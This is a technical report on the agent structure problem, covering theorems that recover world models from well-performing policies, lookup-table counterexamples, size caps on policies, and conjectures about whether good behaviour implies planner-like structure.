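Suppose that a lamp is off and that pressing its switch turns it on with probability *p*, which the tester doesn't know. The tester sets the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press first, then make 50 attempts to turn the lamp on, of which at most *k* succeed;
- wait first, then make 50 attempts, of which more than *k* succeed.

The first action only records which option the agent has chosen. An attempt means pressing the switch while the lamp is off, so the agent has to get the lamp off again between attempts. It can always do this eventually, because the theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, and there is no deadline. The agent can't change the chance that an attempt succeeds, so the outcome depends on its first choice and on luck.

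If *p* = 0.3, the chances are as follows:

| *k* | At most *k* successes | More than *k* successes | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 92% | More than *k* |
| 14 | 45% | 55% | More than *k* |
| 15 | 57% | 43% | At most *k* |
| 20 | 95% | 5% | At most *k* |

An optimal policy switches from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*" at *k* = 15, the median number of successes. The tester raises *k* one step at a time, notes where the agent's first action changes, and divides that value, 15, by the 50 attempts to get 0.3. The agent doesn't have to carry out the attempts.

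Most agents are not optimal, so the theorem allows a failure rate *δ*. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. Write *X* for the number of successes in *n* attempts, and *k*\* for the smallest *k* at which the agent chooses "at most *k*". The proof then runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent chose "at most *k*\*", so the guarantee implies that *P*(*X* ≤ *k*\*) is at least (1 − *δ*) *P*(*X* > *k*\*).
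2. One step earlier it chose "more than *k*\* − 1", so *P*(*X* ≥ *k*\*) is at least (1 − *δ*) *P*(*X* < *k*\*).
3. The two probabilities in each step add up to 1. Both *P*(*X* ≤ *k*\*) and *P*(*X* ≥ *k*\*) are therefore at least (1 − *δ*)/(2 − *δ*). This is one half for an optimal policy, which makes *k*\* a median, and about 0.47 when *δ* = 0.1.
4. A point with that much probability on both sides can't be far from the mean, *np*. By a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, the distance is at most √(*np*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *δ*)).

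Dividing by *n* gives the error in the estimate *k*\*/*n*. The goal depth *d* is 2*n* + 1, with one sub-goal for the first action and two for each attempt (make it, then get the required result). In terms of depth, the bound is

> error ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*d* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

For *p* = 0.5, a goal depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, this is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075.

The true error in this case is zero. At *k* = 24, "at most *k*" has a 44% chance and "more than *k*" has a 56% chance. Since 44% is less than nine-tenths of 56%, the agent has to choose "more than *k*". At *k* = 25 the two percentages swap, so it has to switch to "at most *k*" there. With a failure rate of 50%, it could switch anywhere from *k* = 23 to *k* = 27, an error of at most 0.04, compared with a bound of 0.1.

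Even very unreliable agents reveal a lot if their goals are long enough. A failure rate of 99% gives the same bound of 0.075 with 4,500 attempts instead of 50. Rare events are harder to detect. If a transition has a probability below about 1.4%, 50 attempts will more likely than not produce no successes. An optimal policy then chooses "at most *k*" for every *k*, as it would if the transition were impossible.

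Theorem 1 assumes a deterministic policy that meets the guarantee for every goal up to the given depth, but the proof uses only one goal for each threshold *k* and each transition.

### Recovering a model from an agent that has one

Richens and colleagues tried this on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of experience, ranging from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions. They queried the agents with a simpler set of goals, which offered a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures.

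Every amount of training left the agents with some goals, at every depth tested, on which they failed completely. Their worst-case failure rate was therefore 100%, and Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about them. Richens and colleagues measured average regret instead, and found that the recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate:

| Steps of training | Mean error, goal depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
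|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Goals deeper than 50 hardly helped, probably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials is off by about 0.03 on average.

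Each of these model-based agents estimated the transition probabilities and calculated its choices from them, although the recovery method used only the choices. The experiment therefore shows that the method can extract a model from an agent that has one, but not that an agent built without a model acquires one.

### Simpler goals

Written out as a list of acceptable sequences, the goal "at most 25 successes in 50 attempts" has about 6 × 10¹⁴ alternatives. Cifuentes proves that goals with only two alternatives are enough, where the agent chooses between *r* successes in a row and *s* failures in a row. If the lamp turns on with probability *p* = 0.3, an optimal policy prefers three failures in a row (34%) to one success (30%), and one success to four failures in a row (24%). These two preferences imply that *p* is between 0.276 and 0.318. With longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion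 to (log *n*)/*n*, compared with 1/√*n* in the general bound above. Cifuentes also proves this for policies with a failure rate below one half, using runs up to three times as long.

Lu and colleagues use a choice between exactly *r* and exactly *r* + 1 successes in *n* attempts. An optimal policy prefers *r* + 1 when *p* is greater than (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1), so the value of *r* at which its preference switches places *p* in an interval of width 1/(*n* + 1). For *p* = 0.5, *n* = 50 and a failure rate of 0.1, their error bound is about 0.044 instead of 0.075. Certifying the transition still requires a reference value for *p*.

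### Random policies and average regret

A policy that tosses a coin to make its first choice achieves at least half of the best possible chance of success on each of these goals, yet the tester learns nothing from its choices. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half when extending Theorem 1 to random policies. The tester looks for the value of *k* at which the policy becomes more likely to choose "at most *k*". In the example with *p* = 0.5, 50 attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, the error bound rises from 0.075 to 0.12. Hidden state doesn't change this bound, provided the goals still concern the true state, as they do in the dark maze of the previous section.

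Nayebi replaces the guarantee for every goal with a limit on average regret, and also allows random policies. The proof depends on how much regret a wrong choice adds. If the two options have success chances of 51% and 49%, choosing the worse one adds very little, so low regret doesn't show that the policy can tell them apart. If the chances are 75% and 25%, always choosing the worse one gives a regret of 67%. A policy with low average regret can therefore make only a few mistakes when the options are clearly different. The resulting bound on the average error is looser than the earlier ones. With 50 attempts and an average regret of 1%, it is about 0.2, plus a term that shrinks as 1/*n*.

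A policy can also have a low average regret while encoding very little about its environment. Take an environment with 20 states and five actions in which each action leads to five equally likely states. Of the 2,000 possible transitions, 1,500 have a probability of 0 and 500 have a probability of 0.2. A policy that always chooses "at most *k*" is wrong only for the 500, and only when *k* is below 10. It is therefore wrong on 5,000 of 102,000 goals, so its average regret is below 5%. The model recovered from its choices puts every probability at 0, yet the average error is only 0.05. With 1,000 states, the same policy would have an average regret of about 0.1%. This doesn't contradict Nayebi's theorem, but a small average regret on these goals is little evidence of a world model unless it is also small compared with one divided by the number of states.

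Nayebi also shows how to recover probabilities when the agent can't see the whole state. Yes-or-no bets on the closed box didn't show whether the light was red with probability *r* = 0.6 or *r* = 0.9. The tester can instead ask the agent to choose between a bet on red and each of ten lottery tickets, whose chances of winning are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. An optimal agent prefers red to six of the tickets if *r* = 0.6 and to nine if *r* = 0.9. For *K* tickets and an average regret of *δ*, the mean squared error of the estimate of *r* is at most 2*δ* + 1/(4*K*²).

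Another of Nayebi's theorems concerns memory. Suppose two histories end at forks that look identical, but turning left leads to the exit with probability 0.9 after one history and 0.1 after the other. If a policy's memory is in the same state after both, it has to bet the same way on whether a left turn will work. Its regret, averaged over the two histories, is then at least 44%. Merged tables also have to keep such histories apart, and Nayebi's theorem gives a lower bound on their regret if they don't.

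### Adapting to a changed environment

The goals above vary while the environment stays the same. In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) kept the goal fixed and varied the environment. They proved that an agent that adapts well enough to a large set of changes must have learned a causal model of which variables affect which others, and how strongly.

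For example, suppose someone has to decide whether to take an umbrella without looking outside, and should take it if the chance of rain is above one half. The needle of a barometer in the hall usually points to "low" before rain. A tester wants to find *r*, the chance of rain when somebody has forced the needle to "low". The tester tells the person that somebody has forced the needle with probability *q*, and that otherwise something has prevented rain. The overall chance of rain is *qr*, so the best decision changes when *qr* = 0.5. If the person starts taking the umbrella at *q* = 0.625, then *r* is 0.8. By repeating this with the needle forced to "high", the tester can find out whether moving the needle affects the rain, which records of past weather and needle readings can't show by themselves.

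The proof finds every part of the causal model in this way, from the mixtures at which the best decision changes. It has several conditions:

- The agent knows which change has happened, and copes with every mixture of changes of this type.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment, so no single decision is always right.
- The decision doesn't affect the environment except through the final score. Taking an umbrella meets this condition because it has no effect on the weather, but moving through a maze does not.
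- The environment isn't one of a vanishingly small set of exceptions. In one of these, a variable affects only how widely another variable is spread, while the score depends only on its average.

If the agent has small regret instead of being optimal, the recovered model's errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may lack some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good policies for these changes.

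Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose two parts of the state change at the same moment, and one causes the other. The transition probabilities don't generally show which is the cause, and an agent can pursue any goal in the original environment without knowing. But if somebody takes control of one part, the agent needs to know which part is the cause to predict the other.

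### When the goal arrives after the data

John Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, depends on the regulator receiving data about a system and choosing what to store before it learns which decision it has to make. It then has to act on what it stored together with the new information.

Suppose a regulator observes ten tosses of a coin and later has to bet on the next toss. It starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. If the bet will always be at even odds, it only has to store one bit, which records the side to bet on. If the odds could be anything, it has to store the number of heads, because any two different counts give different chances of heads on the next toss, and at some odds the right bet depends on which count it observed. The order of the tosses never affects the right bet. The smallest sufficient memory therefore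 has 11 states, for the counts from 0 to 10, although there are 1,024 possible sequences.

Wentworth's general argument has the same two parts. Bayes' rule turns the data into a probability for each possible state of the system. If two sets of data lead to the same probabilities, the best action is the same for any later decision, so a regulator that stores as little as possible stores the same thing for both. If they lead to different probabilities, and the possible decisions are varied enough, the best action differs for at least one decision, so the regulator has to store something different for each set. The stored information therefore corresponds one-to-one with the probabilities, which is why Wentworth calls it a model.

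Four conditions are necessary: the regulator makes the best possible decisions, it has to keep the data until later, it stores no more than it needs, and the later decisions vary enough that every difference in the probabilities matters. The third condition is demanding because it excludes a regulator that remembers all ten tosses in order. That regulator bets just as well, and anyone could calculate the probabilities from its memory, but the memory doesn't correspond one-to-one with them.

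Unlike the original theorem, the repaired version shows what the regulator stores, but not how it uses that memory to choose an action. A lookup table with one row for each combination of count and odds could be used to choose every bet.

### A lookup table that passes

A lookup table can also be optimal on the goals used to prove Theorem 1. The following example table is original to this report.

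Take an environment with 20 states and five actions, and test goals with 50 attempts each. A tester specifies a goal by naming a starting state *s*, an action *a*, a resulting state *s*′ and a threshold *k*. There are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transitions and 51 thresholds, from 0 to 50. The policy consists of two lists:

- **Answers.** One bit for each transition and threshold records whether "at most *k*" or "more than *k*" is more likely. This takes 2,000 × 51 = 102,000 bits.
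- **Directions.** One entry for each pair of states gives an action that has some chance of bringing the agent a step closer from the first state to the second. There are 400 entries of 3 bits each, or 1,200 bits.

The whole policy takes 103,200 bits, about 13 kilobytes. It runs like this:

1. Look up the bit for the goal and take the first action that goes with that answer.
2. From then on, if the current state is *s*, take action *a*. Otherwise look up the direction from the current state to *s* and take that action.

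The policy doesn't count its successes or check *k* again, because that information wouldn't improve its later moves. If a move goes wrong, it looks up the direction from its current state. Every state has some chance of leading to *s*, and there is no deadline, so the policy is certain to make all 50 attempts. Its first choice is always the more likely of the two, so it is optimal on all 102,000 goals.

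The lookup table never generates candidate actions or predicts a result while it runs. Whoever filled in the answers had to find out which option was more likely, but could have done so by trying both many times. The directions aren't essential either. As in the dark maze, an agent moving at random will eventually make all the attempts, so a policy with the 102,000 answers and a source of random numbers is optimal too.

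Theorem 1 still holds for this table. If a transition has a probability of 0.3, its 51 bits are 15 for "more than" followed by 36 for "at most". This is 15 in unary, which writes a number as that many marks. Dividing 15 by 50 gives 0.3. The median number of successes is always within 1 of the mean, so the error in this estimate is at most 0.02. The table therefore contains an approximate world model by the definition used so far.

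A shorter version would store the position of the switch for each transition as a 6-bit binary number, so the answers would take 12,000 bits instead of 102,000. The policy would make its first choice by comparing *k* with the stored number. This version looks much more like a model of the environment, but it contains the same information and still doesn't search.

The table has no entry for other goals, such as visiting state 7 and then state 12 without passing through state 3. Its probabilities would help someone plan a route, but it has no procedure for planning one.

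### The set of all goals

The table doesn't meet the condition in the theorem's statement, which covers every goal up to the given depth. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals of depth *n* grows doubly exponentially, roughly as

> 2 to the power 2^(*n* × states × actions).

For 20 states, five actions and a depth of 101, the exponent is 2¹⁰¹⁰⁰, a number with over 3,000 digits. Writing down a typical goal from this set takes about 2¹⁰¹⁰⁰ bits, so no tester could state one, let alone build a table of answers.

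Goals with at most two alternatives are more realistic. The same formula gives roughly 2²⁰²⁰⁰ such goals, or about 10⁶⁰⁸¹, and each takes about 20,200 bits to write down. A tester could therefore pose any one of them, but no physical table could have a row for each. A policy that did well on all of them would have to calculate its answers from something much smaller than such a table. The obvious way is to use the transition probabilities to compare possible courses of action, as a planner does, although none of these theorems proves that this is the only way.

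### Information without a mechanism

The recovery methods use only a policy's choices, so they recover the same model from a planner and from a lookup table of the planner's answers. Such a theorem therefore shows that the policy contains information about the world, not that a mechanism uses it. Richens and colleagues write that Theorem 1 establishes the existence of a world model in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)".

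Similarly, someone could use a printed tide table to work out how long the Moon takes to go round the Earth, but the table doesn't calculate anything.

Some of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term is still surprisingly ambiguous, and even a policy that only outputs actions can count as implicitly containing a model. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that many artificial-life systems perform tasks with no apparent model, but argues that an observer can still interpret any agent that succeeds at regulation in terms of a model. Because this interpretation is available for every successful regulator, it can't show which of them have a planner.

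Richens and colleagues also conclude from Theorem 1 that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. In reinforcement learning, a model-free method trains a policy without explicitly building a model of the environment. The theorem is compatible with such methods succeeding, but it implies that any policy they produce that is good enough at these goals will contain the transition probabilities, even if nobody intended it to.

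*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) recovers world models from a model-free agent's Q-values, its estimates of the reward that will follow each action. In a maze without randomness, the Q-values for a single goal may show only how far away the goal is after each move. They then don't show which cell a move leads to if two cells are equally far from the goal. Distances to a second goal can settle this. When moves have random results, each goal provides one linear equation for the unknown probabilities, so an environment with 20 states needs at least 20 goals in general. In simulated four-room mazes, one goal was enough for almost perfect recovery without randomness, four were enough when wind affected the moves, and 20 were enough when the agent could be teleported.

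An agent that stores Q-values picks the action with the highest value. It compares actions by their expected results, so it is closer to a planner than the table of answers is, but it doesn't work out which state an action leads to.

Letcher and colleagues also trained an agent to move a simulated robot arm to particular positions, using only four goals. They extracted a world model from its Q-values, then trained new policies entirely inside that model to make the arm's joints turn at particular speeds. The new policies were close to optimal, although the original agent had never trained on a goal about speed. The agent's Q-values contained enough information for these tasks, but turning that information into a policy required a separate training procedure.

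## What must a true theorem assume?

The theorems in the previous section assume that a policy performs well and conclude that it contains information about its environment. A theorem that settled the agent structure problem would need a conclusion about the policy's mechanism. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* sketches what such a theorem might look like.

### The limit statement

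The sketch assumes that somebody has defined a function, struct, that gives every policy a degree of agent-like structure between 0 and 1. An ideal agent gets 1, and a lookup table presumably gets 0. Now take all the policies that have a description length of at most *n* bits and a score within *δ* of the ideal after *t* steps. The hoped-for theorem supplies a function *ε* such that every one of these policies satisfies

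> struct(policy) ≥ 1 − *ε*(*t*, *δ*, *n*).

This would be true but useless if *ε* were always 1, so Altair and colleagues want *ε* to approach 0 as *t* grows and *δ* shrinks. (Their formula has *δ* going to infinity, which looks like a slip, since they define it as the distance from ideal performance.) They use this distance rather than the score itself because a policy with two possible actions can produce only 2ᵗ action sequences in *t* steps. Only finitely many scores are therefore possible, and a threshold that kept rising would eventually exclude every policy, including agents.

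They warn that the limit may not exist, because the result can depend on how *t* and *δ* change together. For example, suppose the wall-following robot is scored on the share of the *t* steps it spends at the exit, and it takes 100 more moves than a planner to get there. Its score is then 100/*t* below the planner's. With *δ* = 0.01, it fails at 1,000 steps and passes from 10,000 steps on. If *t* goes to infinity first, it passes for every *δ* above zero, so *ε* stays at 1, but if *δ* goes to zero first, with *t* fixed, it no longer passes.

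Altair and colleagues expect agents to pull ahead of heuristics over time. Here the opposite happens, because the robot has nothing left to do once it reaches the exit. If somebody puts it in a new maze each time it gets out, it falls another 100 moves behind with each maze.

They also list other forms a theorem could take. One is that any policy that does better than average has some agent-like structure. The wall-follower refutes this if none of the mazes have loops. Another is that the agent is the only optimal policy, which is false whenever the class of policies includes the agent's lookup table.

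### Adding conditions

The naive version of the conjecture needs at least seven conditions to exclude the counterexamples in the earlier sections.

| Condition | What returns without it |
|---|---|
| The policy, as written, has at most *n* bits | The full lookup table |
| The test lasts many steps | A full table small enough to fit under the cap |
| The policy must be nearly as fast as the best possible one | The random walker, which eventually visits every cell of any connected maze |
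| The environments differ in ways that change the best action | The wall-follower, and the robot that always walks east |
| The goals vary, and the policy learns its goal only when the run starts | A policy that stores the best action in each state for one reward |
| Some of the state is hidden, or there are too many states to list | The 200-bit table for the grid |
| Some tests lie outside the cases used to build or train the policy | The distilled policy, and the table of common cases |

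A speed requirement excludes the random walker but not every policy that relies on chance. Cifuentes compares random policies with methods for testing whether a number is prime. The Miller–Rabin test uses random numbers and well-known facts such as Fermat's little theorem, while the AKS test uses no random numbers but relies on deeper facts about polynomials. Miller–Rabin is much faster in practice, so a randomised method can be fast even when it relies on simpler mathematics.

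A true theorem must also assume that the task is hard. Altair and colleagues note that a policy might get the maximum score just by choosing its first few actions correctly. The goals that Richens and colleagues use to recover a world model have this weakness, since only the first choice affects the chance of success, and a lookup table can be optimal on them. Altair and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, scoring the policy on parts of the environment increasingly far from it.

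The theorem must assume that the environments differ in ways that matter to the policy, and that the policy isn't told which one it is in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves what such a policy has to remember. Suppose a robot is placed in one of two kinds of building. Both have identical forks, but the exit is on the left in one kind and on the right in the other, and a sign at the entrance shows which kind it is. The robot reaches the fork after ten steps whatever it does, and a correct turn earns 1 point, discounted by 1% for each step taken. If the robot scores within 0.1 of the best possible in both kinds of building, the theorem implies that its memory at the fork must usually differ between them, so that somebody who saw only that memory could tell which kind of building the robot was in at least 89% of the time.

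If the same turn were good enough in both buildings, the robot wouldn't have to remember anything. Yamin and colleagues also show that one can approximately reconstruct the local transition probabilities from a memory that predicts the values of enough one-step goals. Both results hold for a merged lookup table as well as a planner.

An average score can hide a complete failure on rare tasks. Nayebi proves a bound for tests that come in several types. Take a random pair of histories that end in the same observation, and a random test of one type. The policy's memory is inadequate if it is the same after both histories although the test clearly calls for opposite bets. If that type makes up a share *p* of all tests and the average regret is *δ*, the chance of this is at most

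> 2*δ* / (*pc*),

where *c* is about 0.89 if "clearly" means that the right bet wins at least 90% of the time. With an average regret of 1%, the bound is 4.5% for a type that makes up half of the tests. For a type that makes up 1% of them, the formula gives 2.25, which is no limit at all. So the theorem has to require good performance on each type of task, or a regret well below the share of the rarest type.

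Putting the conditions together gives this candidate:

> Take a large set of goals and a large class of environments with hidden state or too many states to list. Suppose that a policy of at most *n* bits learns its goal at the start of each run. Suppose also that, over a long horizon, it achieves every type of goal in every type of environment almost as quickly as the best possible policy, including types that weren't used to build or train it. Then its degree of agent-like structure is at least 1 − *ε*, where *ε* approaches 0 as the horizon grows and the permitted shortfall in speed shrinks.

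Nobody has proved this, and it is not precise enough to prove until someone defines struct and "type". It also leaves open what *n* should be.

### Where to set the size cap

The cap has to be at least the length of the shortest agent, or it will exclude the policies the theorem is about. It also has to be below the length of the shortest lookup table that performs well enough.

Suppose the smallest agent takes up one million bits, receives binary observations and chooses between two actions. Its full table for *T* steps has 2^(*T*+1) − 2 rows of one bit each.

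| Horizon in steps | Full table in bits | Caps that admit the agent but not the table |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 524,286 | None |
| 19 | 1,048,574 | 1,000,000 to 1,048,573 |
| 30 | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 1,000,000 to about 2.1 × 10⁹ |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 1,000,000 to about 2.5 × 10³⁰ |

A suitable cap exists from 19 steps on, and the range of suitable caps soon becomes so wide that the exact choice hardly matters for excluding full tables.

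This calculation assumes that the table needs a separate row for every history. If histories can share rows, as they do for the robot that tracks whether it has passed an odd number of red lamps, the merged table may stay smaller than the agent however long the test lasts, in which case the range is empty.

The permitted shortfall also allows a smaller table. Suppose each step counts equally and the policy must get 90% of its actions right. A table that covers 18 steps and then repeats a default action that is right half the time gets about 20 out of 22 steps right. It would pass a 22-step test with about half of the permitted bits, although a full table for 22 steps would need over 8 million bits.

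The range of size caps that would work depends on the variety of mazes as much as on the horizon. In a single 100-cell grid, any cap that allows the 80,000-bit planner also allows the 200-bit table. Suppose instead that there are many mazes and the robot sees a map of the maze at the start of each run. The planner can read the map, so it stays the same size however many mazes there are. A collection of tables needs at least 200 bits for each maze, so it is larger than the planner once there are more than 400 mazes.

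The planner stays small only because every maze has the same rules. If each environment had its own arbitrary rules, and the policy had to contain them from the start, the planner would also need a new entry for each environment and might grow as fast as the tables. The environment class must therefore be varied but have a short description.

### What else fits under the cap?

An assumption that rules out lookup tables doesn't rule out small sets of rules. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026) reports learned policies for standard planning problems. Five rules were enough for stacking blocks, six for a ferry problem and nine for a problem about preparing snacks. None of these three policies includes a "choose" rule, which searches among alternatives, though policies for some of the other problems do.

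Any cap that admits a planner will also admit a five-rule policy, so only the choice of tasks can exclude that policy. A class of block-stacking problems would not exclude it, however many blocks there were. The class has to include problems that no short set of rules can solve without search.

If each heuristic takes 1,000 bits and handles one type of situation, a million bits can hold 1,000 heuristics. These cover only half of all cases if there are 2,000 equally common types, but if each type is half as common as the one before, ten heuristics cover 99.9% of cases. Altair and colleagues propose giving more weight to environments with shorter descriptions, which could create a similar imbalance. If the weight halves with each extra bit, an environment whose description is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. A few heuristics could then perform well on average, which is another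 reason for the theorem to require good performance on every type of situation.

Distilled policies are larger, but they also fit in most of the permitted range. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to copy Stockfish has 270 million parameters, or about 4.3 billion bits at 16 bits each, which is tiny compared with a table of chess positions. A cap just above the length of the shortest chess program that searches would exclude the network, but the search program might take far too long to choose each move.

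*Looped Actor* (2026) proves a result about policies that take the same time over every decision, as a single-pass network does. In the environment it considers, no optimal policy under a certain size cap can be fast in every state. The states are strings of *n* bits, long enough to contain the text of any program under the cap. If such a program is optimal, it can't finish within *n*² steps in the state that contains its own text. One way to arrange this is to reward the action that the program in the state would *not* choose within *n*² steps. A program that finished in time on its own text would then choose an unrewarded action, so it wouldn't be optimal.

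A policy with a fixed running time therefore has to spend more than *n*² steps on every state of that length, even the easy ones. A policy that can stop early spends less time on the easy states. So a theorem with a size cap and a limit on average running time could exclude fixed-time networks from some environments. This environment is artificial, though, and spending longer on difficult states doesn't require planning.

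For naturally occurring tasks, the best way to exclude distilled policies is probably to test the network on new rules and goals. This works if the network has only learned which moves tend to be good. A network that passes may have learned to plan, or it may have learned heuristics general enough to cover the new cases.

A non-trivial theorem has to show that, for some natural class of tasks, every policy that performs well without agent-like structure is larger or slower than an agent. If the cap is simply set below the smallest such policy, the theorem is true by definition, like the version that Scott Garrabrant dismissed as trivial.

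### Letting the environment class grow instead

Altair and colleagues' other suggestion is to enlarge the environment class until a given table runs out of rows. This needs no cap, and the theorem would then be about any single policy that keeps performing well as the class grows without limit.

A true theorem must assume that the policy is fixed before the larger class, which adds longer horizons or new observations. If the class is fixed first, a lookup table for that class can exist, whatever its size.

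This avoids having to choose *n* but creates two other difficulties. A planner with limited memory will also fail once the mazes are too big for it to store a map, so the theorem would have to let memory grow while the program stays the same. The 128-bit wall-follower works in loop-free mazes of every size, so adding larger ones would never exclude it, and the growing class would also have to include new kinds of problem.

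A growing class also provides less information about any particular system. A trained network has a known size, and its developers can test it in only finitely many environments. A theorem with a size cap could use those facts to derive a minimum degree of structure, but a theorem about an endless sequence of classes would also need a result about how quickly non-agents fail.

### A planner with no separate world model

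The theorem's conclusion must be stated as carefully as its assumptions. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, John Wentworth requires the search process and the world model to be separate subsystems, each with its own Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that carries all the statistical information passing between the inside and the outside. Wentworth allows for accidents, such as a cosmic ray that changes part of the world model, as long as they act as random noise.

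Alex Flint's program, described in the first section, can reach the right plan even though it doesn't store its overall beliefs. For example, suppose a robot has to choose between a left and a right door, and the exit is equally likely to be on either side. The robot then hears a noise that had a 9% chance of occurring if the exit is on the left and a 1% chance if it is on the right.

A robot with separate parts first calculates that the exit is on the left with probability 90%, stores this, and then picks the left door. Flint's program stores only a number that represents how strongly it favours the left door, starting at 0. It repeats three steps:

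1. Pick one of the two possible worlds at random.
2. Calculate how probable the noise was in that world.
3. Add that probability to the stored number if the exit is on the left in that world, or subtract it if the exit is on the right.

Half of the rounds add 0.09 and half subtract 0.01, so the number rises by 0.04 per round on average. After 100 rounds it is about 4, and the robot goes left, although it has never calculated or stored the 90% figure.

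A reader asked in the comments on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* whether such a program still does its modelling independently of its planning. Here it does, to some extent, since step 2 uses only the observation and the imagined world. The program also stores the observation and how probable the noise would be in each world, so it has the information needed to calculate the 90%. Flint suspected that modelling and planning could be entangled further, until it was hard to say objectively that the program formed a world model at all.

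Flint replied to the reader in 2025 that for every agent with separate parts there is an equally good one without them, so the best agents need not have separate parts. This holds only if we ignore how much computation each agent uses. Flint acknowledged in the original comment that the entangled program generally needs more. If there were a million possible worlds and the observations fitted only one, the entangled program would need about a million rounds for each useful adjustment, while a program with a stored model could find the right world once and reuse it. A speed requirement might therefore favour separation, which would fit Flint's suggestion of proving that the most efficient version has to separate modelling from planning.

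A definition of agent-like structure that requires functionally separate parts could exclude humans, the clearest examples of agents. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), the parts of the brain that make predictions are not functionally separate from those that control muscles, store memories and process the senses.

Dovetail's page *Agent* gives a more flexible definition. It adds a boundary and channels for input and output to the usual three parts, but allows the world model to be "mixed up with its planning strategy". Dovetail also suggests defining an ideal agent and then measuring how far other systems are from it. The struct function could work this way, with Flint's program scoring below 1 but well above a lookup table.

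Another commenter, Tor Økland Barstad, pointed out that a powerful optimiser might convert its problem into a different one and search for a solution to that instead. Finding a route through a maze, for instance, can become a logic puzzle whose variables don't look like cells or walls. A definition of struct would have to cover world models translated in this way.

### Planners that nothing uses

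A policy can also contain a complete planner that has no effect. Suppose the wall-follower also has a map, a mark for the exit and an 80,000-bit route-finder, but the program discards every route it finds. All the parts of an agent are present, but every move still comes from the 128-bit table.

If the theorem concluded only that a policy *contains* a planner, this policy would confirm it. Adding a planner that doesn't decide the actions would also turn almost any small counterexample into a confirmation. So struct has to measure whether the planner decides the actions, for example by changing the planner's predictions and checking whether the policy acts differently.

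That check belongs in the definition of structure, not among the theorem's assumptions. Richens and colleagues point out a risk of circular reasoning in research that looks for world models inside networks. Requiring an agent to adapt its behaviour when someone changes its internal model amounts to assuming that it has one.

A program might also follow a simple rule for the first *T* steps and plan only after that, so no measurement of its performance up to step *T* would reveal the planner. This doesn't contradict the limit statement, which gives only a minimum degree of structure, but a low minimum would not show that a system has no planner.

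### What Rice's theorem rules out

Garrabrant asked whether some class of architectures could be defined equally well by what its members do and by how their code is written, and worried that this might conflict with the spirit of Rice's theorem. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) explains that the theorem rules out only a general procedure, so a machine may still be able to decide whether a particular function has some property. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) applies the theorem to agents that interact with an environment and concludes that no procedure can decide a non-trivial property of their behaviour in all cases.

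Garrabrant's question runs into a problem if we make a working agent finish an arbitrary calculation before its first move. The program behaves like an agent if the calculation ends and otherwise does nothing, and no procedure can always determine whether it will end. The planner is in the code either way, so searching the code for planners can't identify exactly the programs that behave like agents.

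But the agent-like structure conjecture is only that behaviour implies structure. The program that never finishes its calculation has the structure without the behaviour, so it is not a counterexample. Rice's theorem also does not apply if there are finitely many environments to test, a fixed horizon and a time limit for each action, because a tester can then find the score by running the policy.

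Struct may also be undecidable, depending on its definition. If it depends on whether a program *ever* uses its planner, no procedure can calculate it for all programs. Altair and colleagues include "Agent structure is formally undecidable" in their list of possible theorems. Even if that is true, a lower bound on struct could still hold for every policy that performs well, although it would be impossible to calculate the exact value in every case. Garrabrant thought a probabilistic claim that also covered a program's causal history might have a chance of avoiding the conflict.

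### Do short proofs point to planners?

One commenter replied to Garrabrant with a different conjecture: "Every short proof of agentic behavior points out agentic architecture." It shifts attention from the program to why the program works.

We can give a short proof that a planner succeeds in every maze of some large class by showing that its world model is accurate and that its search always finds a route if there is one. For an arbitrary table with 2.5 × 10³⁰ rows, we might have to check the rows one by one. If somebody generated the table from a planner, we can give a much shorter proof by showing that the planner works and that the table records its choices. This proof relies on a planner in the table's history, as we would expect from Garrabrant's longer version of the conjecture.

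Used planners and unused ones would also come apart. A proof that the padded wall-follower escapes would never need to mention its route-finder.

Simple rules are the main difficulty for the short-proof conjecture. The proof that a wall-follower visits every cell of a loop-free maze and the proof about the random walker each take a few sentences and don't refer to a planner. The conjecture therefore needs a demanding definition of agentic behaviour that includes most of the conditions in the candidate theorem. It also needs a standard for "short", because checking all 100 rows of the grid table takes little work.

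The no-coincidence conjecture has a similar form but concerns logic circuits. Roughly, if a circuit has a property that would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random circuit, some short piece of advice should enable a fast checker to recognise the circuit. The checker must also reject 99% of random circuits, whatever advice it receives. The conjecture's proposers ultimately want a checker that uses a structural explanation of the circuit. Gurkenglas, in *All of Gurkenglas's Comments + Replies*, quoted that aim and asked one of the proposers, Eric Neyman, why the conjecture uses 99%. Neyman answered that it was a simple way to state the conjecture without working out how the figure should depend on the circuit's size or the checker's running time. He added that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

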